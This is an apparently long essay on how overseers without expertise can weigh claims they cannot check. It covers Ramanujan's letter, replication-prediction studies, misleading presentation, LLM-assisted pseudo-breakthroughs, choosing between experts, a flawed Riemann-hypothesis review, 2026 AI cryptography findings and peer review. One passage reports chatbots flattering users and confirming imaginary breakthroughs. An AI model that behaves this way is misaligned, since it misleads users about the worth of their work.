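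The typesetting test is much easier to apply. Aaronson estimates that it catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, and he named two people with real breakthroughs who don't use TeX, David Deutsch and Lov Grover. Suppose 2% of correct papers also fail the test. Failing then divides the odds that a paper is right by 30 (0.60 / 0.02), while passing multiplies them by about 2.5 (0.98 / 0.40). So bad typesetting was much stronger evidence against a proof than good typesetting was for one.

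### Ramanujan's letter to Hardy

Aaronson worried that hasty rejection would make him miss "some 21st-century Ramanujan". Srinivasa Ramanujan was a 25-year-old accounts clerk at the port of Madras when he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in January 1913. Hardy printed the letter in *Srinivasa Ramanujan*, his obituary of him for the Royal Society. Ramanujan wrote that he had no university education, that he was "striking out a new path" for himself, and that local mathematicians could not follow him in his "higher flights". He also claimed to have a formula that gave the number of primes below any given number with negligible error. He sent more than 120 results with the letter, but hardly any proofs.

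Ramanujan's letter does badly on all three lists. It scores roughly 36 points on Baez's index: the starting −5, then 10 for mentioning his schooling, 10 for stressing that he worked alone, 20 for praising a theory without explaining it, and 1 for the apparently absurd statement that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … equals −1/12. A kinder reader would waive some of these points, since Ramanujan mentioned his schooling to admit how little he had. He also showed some of Langmuir's symptoms. He claimed great accuracy, and when Hardy asked for proofs, he replied that nobody could follow his methods from a single letter. The letter shows some of Aaronson's signs too. Ramanujan built on almost no earlier work and, as Wolfram notes in *Who Was Ramanujan?*, opened with a well-known technique that he seemed to think was new.

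Other mathematicians had already passed Ramanujan over. His supporters in Madras sent some of his work to M. J. M. Hill, a professor at University College London. Hill replied on 3 December 1912 that Ramanujan had fallen into the "pitfalls" of divergent series, which are sums that do not settle on a finite value. He pointed out that all three series in front of him had infinite sums and recommended a textbook. He also complained that Ramanujan's printed paper used unexplained symbols and referred to a section that did not exist. Ramanujan apparently also wrote to H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson at Cambridge, but neither answered. According to Wolfram, both worked in areas far from Ramanujan's.

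Hill was right by the ordinary definition of a sum, but mathematicians can also give −1/12 a precise meaning. The zeta function equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when s is greater than 1, and there is a standard way to extend it to other values of s. At s = −1, the series would be 1 + 2 + 3 + …, and the extended function equals −1/12. Ramanujan's result was correct in this sense, but he had written it in a way that looked like a beginner's mistake.

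Hardy first took the letter for a fraud. But according to an account on the website of the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai, he kept thinking about it through a lecture and a game of tennis. Only a genius could have faked such theorems, and he wondered whether a fraud of genius was more likely than an unknown mathematician of genius. That evening he went through the pages with his collaborator J. E. Littlewood. They recognised some of the results as correct and already known. According to *Science Musings* (1987), Hardy could prove others only with difficulty, and a few were unlike anything he had seen. He concluded that those must be true because nobody could have made them up.

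In his reply of 8 February, Hardy still asked for proofs, and he sorted the results into those already known, those that were new and curious, and those that seemed new and important. Wolfram writes that the only results Hardy immediately placed in the last group were the ones about counting primes. These turned out to be wrong. Ramanujan had found the main terms of the correct formulas, but his approximations were much less accurate than he believed. Hardy, a leading specialist, could tell from one evening's reading that Ramanujan was extraordinary, but not that Ramanujan's most important claim was false.

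Some of the other results are open to a check that needs no specialist at all. One of Ramanujan's formulas says that

1^13 / (e^(2π) − 1) + 2^13 / (e^(4π) − 1) + 3^13 / (e^(6π) − 1) + … = 1/24.

Anyone with a scientific calculator can work out the first five terms, which are 0.001871, 0.028568, 0.010383, 0.000816 and 0.000028. They add up to 0.041666, and 1/24 is 0.041667. A crank would be unlikely to get so close by luck, let alone with formula after formula, though the match doesn't prove the formula. Ramanujan asked for this kind of check when he wrote "Verify the results I give" in his second letter.

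If Hardy had not replied, Hill, Baker and Hobson would never have discovered that they had wrongly rejected Ramanujan. A recipient can read on without believing the claims, and even a small chance that the work is good can justify an evening's reading, because missing a Ramanujan would be a much greater loss. Someone who gets such letters every week still has to choose which to read closely, and the lists can help. Before discarding a letter that does badly on them, the recipient can ask for one surprising result that is quick to check. An overseer who relies on a specialist's dismissal should also ask how much the specialist read, since Hill was judging three series, while Hardy had more than a hundred results.

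### How well readers predict replication

Psychologists have measured how well people can judge a study by reading about it, usually by asking them to predict whether it will replicate, meaning that a repeat of the study will find the same result. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2020) tested 233 people without a doctorate in psychology, using short descriptions of 27 well-known studies. Those who read only the descriptions were right 59% of the time. Those who were also told the strength of the original statistical evidence were right 67% of the time.

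*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) compared beginners, nearly all undergraduates, with people who had more training in research methods. After discussing the claims in groups, the beginners correctly classified 69% as replicable or not, and the experienced participants 61%. When scored on how close each probability estimate came to the outcome, the two groups got 0.58 and 0.57, and the difference was not significant.

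These figures are less impressive than they sound. Of the 29 claims, 19 replicated, so a person who answered "yes" every time without reading anything would have been right 66% of the time. If that person had also claimed to be certain each time, they would have scored 0.66 on the finer measure, higher than both groups. A simple rule based on the original study's P value, a standard measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, classified 76% correctly. Readers could have looked up that one number, which held the useful information, and much of what their own judgment added was noise.

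Experts vary even more. Marcoci and colleagues pooled four earlier projects in which researchers used prediction markets to bet on whether findings would replicate, with the price of a bet serving as a forecast. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023), small groups of researchers made private estimates, discussed them and then revised them.

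| Who made the forecasts | Claims | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople with a description only | 27 in social science | 59% |
| Laypeople also told the strength of evidence | 27 in social science | 67% |
| Beginners after discussion | 29 from COVID-19 preprints | 69% |
| Experienced participants after discussion | 29 from COVID-19 preprints | 61% |
| Researchers betting in markets | 103 in social science | 73% |
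| Researchers in structured groups | 25 in social science | 84% |
| Experts on established theories in new settings | 22 in social science | 50% |
| Experts on mouse studies of cancer | 5 in cancer biology | 30% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the claims differed in difficulty and in how many held up. The cancer result rests on only five studies, none of which replicated, so the 30% mostly reflects the experts' optimism. But these experts were too optimistic despite having published about 90 papers each on average.

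Lay intuition probably looks more reliable in social science than it is in fields such as physics. Claims in social science are usually about how people behave, so readers' experience with other people gives them some basis for judging which claims are plausible. Ordinary life gives them no basis for judging whether a magnetic field can hold a gas at millions of degrees. In physics, everyday intuition can even mislead, since much of what physicists have established would seem absurd to a newcomer.

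The base rate also helps. When about two-thirds of claims are true, a reader who believes most of them will do quite well. But if a reader is right 59% of the time on true and false claims alike, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.59 / 0.41, or about 1.4. If only one in a thousand claims of a certain kind is true, the reader's approval of such a claim would raise its probability from 0.1% to about 0.14%.

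### Presentation that misleads

Readers also respond to features of a text that have nothing to do with whether it is right. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with a statement about the brain that added nothing to the logic. Non-experts found the explanations, especially the bad ones, more satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience, but neuroscience experts did not. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found the same effect in new experiments.

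McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that a brain image made an article's reasoning seem better. But Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found that brain images had little or no influence. So the pictures probably don't mislead people the way the words seem to.

Mathematics can have a similar effect. In *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts, one of which included a meaningless equation from an unrelated paper. Participants tended to rate that abstract higher, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. This was a single online experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the repeated work on neuroscience.

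Clear writing can make a claim seem easier to judge than it is. Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) found that lay readers were more easily persuaded by medical claims when the text was simple, and more willing to trust their own judgement of them. Scharrer and other colleagues got a similar result in 2017 with real popular science articles. The half-hour lesson in nuclear physics that Perón received may have worked this way, because listeners can easily forget that they cannot check an explanation when they are able to follow it.

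### When polish costs nothing

A polished paper used to be weak evidence of competence because polish was hard to fake. Someone who could write with the right terms, references and notation had usually spent years in a field and learned which ideas don't work. Language models can now supply the terms and notation to people who lack that knowledge.

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) uses a likelihood ratio to explain how a document's convincing appearance loses its value as evidence. True claims can nearly always be made to look convincing, so the strength of this evidence depends almost entirely on how often false claims look convincing too. If they do so as often as true ones, the document's appearance provides no evidence that its claim is true.

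Evidence can feel stronger than it is, and the gap has been called "phantom evidence". Suppose a reader treats a detailed result as one hit among a million possibilities, but the system that produced it can give only about 50 outputs that differ in ways that matter for the judgement. A false claim then has a 1 in 50 chance of looking convincing. If true claims look convincing 90% of the time, the real likelihood ratio (how many times more likely a true claim is to look convincing than a false one) is 0.9 × 50 = 45, but the reader feels one of 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000.

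Selection makes this worse. If the claimant generates 20 independent versions and shows only the best, the chance that at least one looks convincing without being true is 1 − (1 − 1/50)^20, or about 33%. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.33, or about 2.7. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly a striking result can become weak evidence when the reader doesn't know how many attempts came before it.

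Rewriting a report cannot fix this, because it adds no information about the world beyond what was in the data. Kamitani and Shirakawa instead recommend measuring how often convincing results appear when the claimed effect is absent, much as the Huemul committee fired Richter's arc without fuel. An overseer can try a rough version of this test on a proposal by asking a chatbot to write one for a theory known to be false. If the chatbot's proposal is equally impressive, the impressive writing in the original should count for very little.

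Trying to spot AI-written text is not a dependable alternative. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies in which people tried to tell AI-generated material from human work, and found that they generally did little better than chance. Average accuracy was 58% for technical and professional texts such as application statements, essays and manuscripts. Twenty experienced surgeons reviewing full-length papers in their own field correctly identified whether a human or AI had written them 54% of the time. Many of the studies were small, and two people who rated applications to a physiotherapy course were right at least 97% of the time. But in several studies, the evaluators thought the AI-generated documents were better than the human ones.

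Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether a claim is true, because AI systems now produce important true results. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026), reports that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI also produced a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. In November 2026, Aaronson wrote in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that experts were preparing new write-ups, which he hoped would be easier to understand than the AI's. A reader who judged the proof by the clarity of its writing could have rejected it even though it was correct.

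These successes raise the base rate of correct mathematical claims from a leading laboratory. They add much less credibility to a stranger's claim to have solved a famous problem with a chatbot, because such claims have a much worse record.

### Breakthroughs made with a chatbot

Fortnow usually receives roughly one supposed P versus NP proof a month. In April 2025 he received seven in two weeks and did not know why. By September, imaginary breakthroughs were common enough that an AI researcher who writes as eggsyntax published *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a guide for people who might have one.

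The guide's warning signs partly replace the older ones. One is that the person has never published peer-reviewed research in the field. Another is that a chatbot confirmed the breakthrough during a long conversation, or with its memory of earlier conversations switched on. The chatbot has praised the person as well as the idea, and may have told them that their doubts show the idea is right. The theory often combines several fields and uses words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence".

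An overseer who sees only the finished paper will miss most of these signs, because they are in the conversation with the chatbot. It therefore helps to ask the claimant how the work was done and whether the full transcript is available. The claimant can withhold or edit the transcript, but asking takes little effort.

The guide recommends three checks. The quickest is to give the work to a different leading model, in a fresh account with memory off, without saying whose work it is. Chatbots tend to approve of their users' ideas, so the person should ask for a critical assessment and decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. The second check is to state a specific hypothesis, publish its predictions, and then run an experiment to test them. The third, which should wait until the experiment is done, is to write a short, plain account and ask others for comments.

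In a comment on the guide, Charlie Steiner objected that the second check is too narrow a standard for science, because researchers also do useful work by building equipment or finding simpler explanations of known results. He preferred to ask whether people know the state of the art in the field they claim to have advanced, and whether they have made the idea useful to other scientists. In reply, eggsyntax accepted much of this but argued that readers who had been fooled would seize on any exception. For an overseer, the second check is probably better when the claim predicts something measurable, and Steiner's questions when it does not.

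The first check takes little effort, but its usefulness depends on who runs it. Fortnow also suggested that authors ask an AI system for a critical review before writing to him. In the first comment below his post, a man who claimed to have proved that P does not equal NP replied that ChatGPT had already reviewed his work in detail and found no logical errors. An AI review reported by the claimant is of little use to anyone else, because the claimant chooses the prompt and can keep trying until the answer is favourable. An overseer should run a new review and treat serious objections as more informative than praise.

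The same man offered 12 papers, more than 100,000 words, and a proof that he said he had verified in Coq, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. Another reader opened the file and found that the main theorem was named "P_not_equal_NP", but the statement it proved was just "True", which holds whatever the answer to P versus NP. Another commenter suggested it would be fairer for someone else to write the formal statement and for the claimant to supply only the proof.

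## Deciding which experts to believe

An overseer who cannot judge a claim can ask a specialist, but specialists sometimes disagree, and the overseer must then decide which to believe. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) called the choice between disagreeing experts the novice/two-expert problem and asked what evidence a layperson could use to choose without becoming an expert.

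Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that laypeople's trust in experts has to be blind because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman replied that someone can lack an expert's reasons for a claim and still have good reasons to think the expert is right. He compared the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could do the same job for experts:

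- the arguments the experts give and how they answer each other;
- whether other experts agree with them;
- what third parties think of their expertise, including the credentials they hold;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

### The arguments they exchange

Laypeople can't check most of the steps in a technical argument, but they can watch how the two sides respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, Goldman takes this as a sign, though an inconclusive one, that the first knows more. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), gives an example. Someone who denies evolution says there are no fossils linking one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, with the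 hind limbs shrinking and the nostrils moving to the top of the head. The denier repeats that there are no such fossils. A listener who has never heard of any of these animals can tell that the denier hasn't addressed the palaeontologist's evidence.

If the denier had said instead that two of the animals were reptiles, the listener would have recognised this as a reply without being able to tell that it was false. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time unless the experts are skilled debaters too. Goldman also warns that coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A listener can also wrongly dismiss a real expert, since Ramanujan could not give Hardy the proofs he asked for. An overseer should therefore give more weight to an objection that someone has plainly dodged than to a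 fluent answer.

### When agreement adds evidence

It is easy to count the experts on each side, but the count can mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He uses Bayes' rule to show that their agreement adds nothing. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for the first and second person's believing it. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is

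[P(X if H is true) / P(X if H is false)] × [P(Y if X and H is true) / P(Y if X and H is false)].

The first fraction measures the evidence from the first expert. The second measures what the second expert adds, and it exceeds 1 only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose the first expert believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and that claim H starts at even odds. The expert's belief in H has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability of H to 80%.

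| Who else agrees | What their agreement adds | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 80% |
| A follower who always agrees | 1 / 1 = 1 | 80% |
| A follower who agrees 40% of the time, whether H is true or false | 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 | 80% |
| A colleague who looks for flaws in the first expert's reasoning | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 86% |
| An equally good expert who works independently | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 94% |

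A thousand followers of either kind would leave the probability at 80%. If two independent experts of the same quality then rejected H, the probability would fall to 20%, even though they would be outnumbered 500 to 1. Goldman therefore denies that creationists would deserve more belief than evolutionary scientists if there were more creationists.

People can also share a weakness without copying one another. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex from its strut and one woman who judges it from its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say a chicken is male and the woman says it is female, an onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely, because only two methods are being used.

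Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle that people whose beliefs depend on someone else's add no further evidence. He argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru example is unconvincing. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has a related objection, which Barnett explains with a student who copies a neighbour's exam answer. If the student first made sure that the neighbour was good at logic, the copied answer gives an outsider some evidence of the neighbour's ability.

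A simple example shows how much a leader's followers can add to the leader's word. Suppose a leader is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 80% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. If the leader endorses a claim that had a 50% chance of being true, its probability rises to 65%. Now suppose the leader has a follower who chooses leaders carefully and would follow 90% of good judges but only 30% of poor ones. The probability rises to 72.5%, even though the follower has never looked at the claim. More followers who chose independently would raise it further, but never above 80%, because their choices are evidence only that the leader is a good judge, and even good judges are wrong 20% of the time.

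Coady is right that followers can provide evidence, and Goldman is right that adding followers is a poor substitute for a second investigation. Coady himself gives only a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. He draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people who decide one after another copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. Suppose each person's private evidence is right 70% of the time and the first two people reach the same conclusion. A third person whose evidence points the other way should still agree with them, and so should everyone after that. Even if a thousand people end up agreeing, an outsider can learn only from the first two people's evidence, which makes the conclusion about 84% likely.

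Outsiders often struggle to tell how independent a group of experts is. Climate contrarians accuse climate scientists of groupthink, but Levy points out that scientists rightly depend on each other a great deal. A biologist accepts evolution partly on trust, and would doubt a result that seemed to contradict it. Only someone who knows the field can say when such reliance goes too far. Barnett offers a more usable test, in which one opinion depends completely on another if anyone who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. Before counting an endorsement, an overseer can ask whether there was any real chance that this person would have refused to give it.

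### Credentials, interests and track records

Degrees, posts, prizes and citations are appraisals by other specialists in a form that anyone can look up. Anderson ranks people by them. Laypeople come at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree, scientists with doctorates in other fields, those trained in the field, those who still do research in it, and finally its leaders. She also has laypeople check three other things:

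- honesty, by looking for conflicts of interest, plagiarism or a habit of misrepresenting opponents;
- responsibility, by asking whether the person shares data, submits to peer review and answers objections;
- consensus, by reading surveys of experts, reviews of the literature and statements from scientific academies.

She advises laypeople to suspend judgement if there is no consensus yet. Using global warming as her example, she argues that all this is easy for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web.

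Deciding was easy in that example partly because academies had already published their conclusions. There may be no survey or academy report on a new vaccine or an unfamiliar proof. Real credentials can also mislead. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Prizes can also come from "facsimile" institutions that such groups set up, so the overseer has to judge the institutions too.

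An expert's interests are often easier to discover than the quality of their work. Goldman cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may pay mainly for studies of their most promising drugs, so this difference does not prove that their studies were wrong. But if a company's studies are almost never unfavourable, one more favourable study is weak evidence, and an unfavourable one deserves attention.

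People can hide who funds their claims, and funding can mislead even when no one lies. According to Levy, for example, the tobacco industry paid for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. He adds that almost every scientist has some incentive to please funders or colleagues, so each side in a dispute can accuse the other of bias. Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares, because an outsider who consults more members of the field will hear the same bias again.

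Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to believe. Non-experts can check some of an expert's past answers, even if they can't judge the present ones, because some answers become easy to check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. People who often get such questions right must have some knowledge that others lack, especially if there were so many possible answers that luck is an unlikely explanation. Their success also gives some reason to trust the people they train.

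Many experts' track records are harder to judge than an astronomer's. Levy notes that a driver can tell that new brakes work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Experts may even disagree about what happened, so economists who made opposite predictions about deaths in a recession could both claim to have been right. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, but other work finds that overall mortality tends to fall in a recession.

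When people use track records to decide whom to believe, those records can also become less reliable. Huang's *Track Records* describes a computer model in which simulated scientists repeatedly toss the same coin and estimate how often it lands heads. They can all see how well the others have predicted the tosses. In one version, the scientists rank each other but form their beliefs only from their own tosses. In the other, they also partly adopt the average opinion of those with the best records. The scientists in the second version ended up with less accurate beliefs, and their standing was a worse guide to their accuracy, because they settled too early on the opinions of a few individuals. Real research is far more complicated than tossing a coin, but the model gives a reason to prefer experts who have built a long record without following others.

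### Does it take an expert to use these criteria?

Levy, writing in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, thinks that Goldman and Anderson ask too much of laypeople. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts judge matters outside their field. Someone who knows how viruses evolve, for instance, may be no good at weighing the harms and benefits of a lockdown. A layperson who decides whether climate scientists are independent enough, or whether their funding distorts their work, is also judging a specialised matter, with even less training than the trespassing expert.

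Levy accepts that people use credentials and consensus, but only to extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the experts whom universities employ, while someone who trusts a misleading news channel will trust the experts it presents, and may check their credentials just as carefully. Levy concludes that it would be more useful to change the surroundings so that reliable sources are easier to recognise. He compares this to the trade associations and regulations that developed when buyers no longer knew sellers personally.

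The argument is convincing for long public disputes in which one side has money and skilled imitators of expertise, but less so for most of the decisions that overseers face. Levy grants that the criteria filter out some bad testimony, and that patterns of training and citation can separate reliable experts from cranks, though not from sophisticated imitators. He also says that if a criterion were useful in a dispute, people would already have used it to settle the dispute. That may be true after twenty years of argument, but nobody has yet applied the criteria to a proposal that a funder has just received.

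Overseers can also choose specialists who have no tie to either side, send one expert's objection to the other in writing, or ask both to predict the result of a test. Levy concedes that judging between two answers may take less expertise than finding one from scratch. Initial trust can rest on successes that anyone can see, such as a correctly predicted eclipse. But the criteria probably cannot help a person who already trusts the wrong institutions in a dispute where nothing is easy to check.

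### The committee that endorsed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, remained open until November 2026, when mathematicians obtained a proof made with AI. In June 2021 Sreenidhi Institute of Science and Technology, an engineering college in Hyderabad, announced that one of its own professors, the physicist Kumar Eswaran, had proved it. The college's press note, *A Proof for the Riemann Hypothesis (RH)* (2021), describes what sounds like a careful review. The college had formed an expert committee, advised by a former head of India's science ministry. The committee invited more than 1,200 mathematicians to comment under their own names, considered the comments and Eswaran's answers, and concluded that the proof was correct.

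Eswaran's argument concerns a sequence that assigns +1 to each whole number with an even number of prime factors and −1 to each with an odd number, counting repeated factors separately. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it gets −1. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if the sum of the first N terms grows roughly no faster than the square root of N. Coin tosses scored as +1 and −1 behave this way, and Eswaran argued that the sequence behaves like coin tosses. But arithmetic determines every term in the sequence. Even if a sequence has equal shares of +1 and −1, long enough runs of one sign can make its sum drift much further than that of coin tosses, and ruling this out is the hard part of the problem.

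The mathematician Dan Romik went through the committee's 208-page report on the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange (2021). He found that only one of the eight committee members was a mathematician. Four members signed the verdict, and one of them was Eswaran's younger brother, a professor of mechanical engineering. The six reviews in the report were as follows:

| Reviewer | Verdict on the proof |
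|---|---|
| Two academics at a Canadian university | Undecided; not familiar enough with parts of the subject |
| Władysław Narkiewicz, a number theorist | Incorrect |
| Germán Sierra, a physicist in Madrid | Not rigorous |
| A physicist on the committee | Correct |
| Another physicist on the committee | Correct |
| Eswaran's brother, also on the committee | Correct |

In an email exchange with Eswaran that fills nearly 60 pages of the report, Narkiewicz said repeatedly that the proof failed. The committee's summary left this out and instead quoted his polite remark that the word "heuristic", which describes reasoning that makes a result plausible without proving it, has no negative meaning. It set Sierra's review aside as incomplete because he had not responded to Eswaran's reply. The committee then declared it had found "no negative arguments that could technically invalidate the proof".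 As Romik points out, this gets the burden of proof backwards, because a mathematician has to show that every step works, while a critic needs to find only one that doesn't.

The long list of invitations made the review look much broader than it was. Only seven people reviewed the proof, about 0.6% of those the committee invited, and three of the seven sat on the committee. Another invitee wrote on the same site that they had looked at the proof briefly and decided not to spend more time on it. Specialists who think a paper is hopeless are often the least likely to review it, so a low response rate is itself a bad sign.

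The claim gained little acceptance outside the college. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which had offered a million dollars for a proof, said he considered the hypothesis open and doubted the merit of the review (The Quint, *Hyderabad Mathematician Claims To Have Proved Riemann Hypothesis*). When someone raised the proof on a forum for users of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, a mathematician replied within fifteen minutes that the error had been well known for years. Another added that the people who believed the proof should be the ones to check it (Fabricius, Massot and colleagues, 2021, *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*).

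This case is also a partial answer to Levy, because a reader could have found most of the problems without any mathematics. The college had an interest in the outcome, the committee members were mostly experts in something else, and nobody could have expected the brother to say no. A journalist with only the press note would have needed to ask only which number theorists with no connection to Eswaran or the college had said the proof was correct, and none had. The journalist would still have had to know to ask number theorists, but that takes much less expertise than judging the proof.

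### How experts vouched for the 2026 cryptography findings

In 2026, AI systems found several weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. Few people could follow the work, and in one case the discoverers did not publish it, so the public had to rely on what other people said and did.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, so until then the agreement of other experts had been evidence against such a weakness.

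HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), on the website PostQuantum.com. In Goldman's terms, this is evidence from interests. It is unusually strong because the designers had a strong interest in defending the system, which they knew better than almost anyone. If designers give up within a day after half of all real attacks but after only 1% of mistaken ones, their withdrawal has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favor of the attack being real. An outsider can observe the withdrawal without understanding the mathematics of lattices.

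On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model about lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. One paper presented a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. Machine-checking the proofs addressed whether the theorems followed, but the public also needed to know whether the systems it was about to adopt were safe.

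People could turn to third parties for this. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* the same month. The panel found that the attack did not break the new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but expected the attack to improve. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST had an interest in defending its own standards, so its reassurance is worth somewhat less than the panel's. Its value as a second opinion also depends on how much of the analysis NIST did itself.

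The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) followed two days later. Each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and in the statement they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards were unaffected.

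The first of Goldman's sources was unavailable because the argument was secret and outside specialists could not examine it. The second was available because two rival companies had separately reached similar conclusions, although outsiders cannot tell without details whether both found the same weaknesses. Britain's cybersecurity agency provided a third-party appraisal. It confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). The agency had learned of the discovery from a US briefing, so its confirmation is strongest if its own cryptographers worked through the mathematics. The companies also had a track record by then, since HAWK's designers had conceded to one of them in July.

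An AI company gains prestige from a discovery like this, so it has an interest in promoting it. But both companies also brought forward their own move to the newer standards, to the first half of 2027, which costs money and effort. Spending money and effort to act on a claim is better evidence of belief than endorsing it. On 2 December, before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the country's most sensitive networks to speed up the same move.

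A hospital can decide whether to bring forward its own move without knowing the secret method. If it acts and the danger turns out to be smaller than it seemed, it has paid early for a change cryptographers were already recommending. If it waits and the danger is real, it may expose its patients' records. Waiting could do more harm, so the hospital should act even if it is far from certain, and the evidence from the companies and the two governments is more than enough to justify that.

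## What referees catch and what hoaxes got past them

Most overseers never choose their own experts. They rely on journals to do it, and treat a published paper as one that competent people have checked. Before publishing a paper, an editor asks a few specialists, called referees or reviewers, whether it is good enough. The more often this process stops bad papers, the more credibility a claim gains by passing. Researchers have measured how often it does so by sending referees papers they knew to be flawed, and hoaxers have run less careful versions of the same test.

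### What a referee does

The editor discards plainly unsuitable papers and sends each of the others to two or more referees. They read the manuscript separately and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it, and then the editor decides. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the work is nearly always unpaid and that graduate students and junior academics do much of it. Reviewers in one trial at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) spent a little under two hours on a manuscript, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

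In two hours, a referee can notice a gap in the description of a method, or a conclusion that goes beyond the results. But referees rarely repeat the experiment, analyse the raw data or run the authors' code. The few exceptions include the chemistry journal *Organic Syntheses*, which publishes a procedure only after an independent laboratory has repeated it, and some computing conferences, which have a separate committee that tries out the authors' software. Elsewhere, referees trust that the authors did what they say they did.

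Referees are badly placed to catch fraud. *Peer Review*, a guide to the process, gives the example of Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean researcher who published two fraudulent papers on stem cells in *Science*. The referees did not have the cells, so they could examine only the manuscripts.

Even an honest paper contains much that a referee cannot settle. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, took ten common criteria from 13 sets of reviewing guidelines and asked which ones a referee can verify when making the decision. They found that only completeness of reporting could be verified fairly reliably. Referees can partly check technical correctness and reproducibility, but no right answer is available yet for novelty or importance. Since journals reject many papers for being unoriginal or unimportant, a rejection may have nothing to do with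 whether the claim is true.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. The study tested whether anonymity makes reviewers more thorough. Reviewers found about as many weaknesses whether or not they knew who wrote the paper, and whether or not they had to sign their reports.

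Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major errors and five minor ones. On average, they found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors in the three papers. They most often noticed biased randomisation, in which the method of assigning patients to treatments favoured one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

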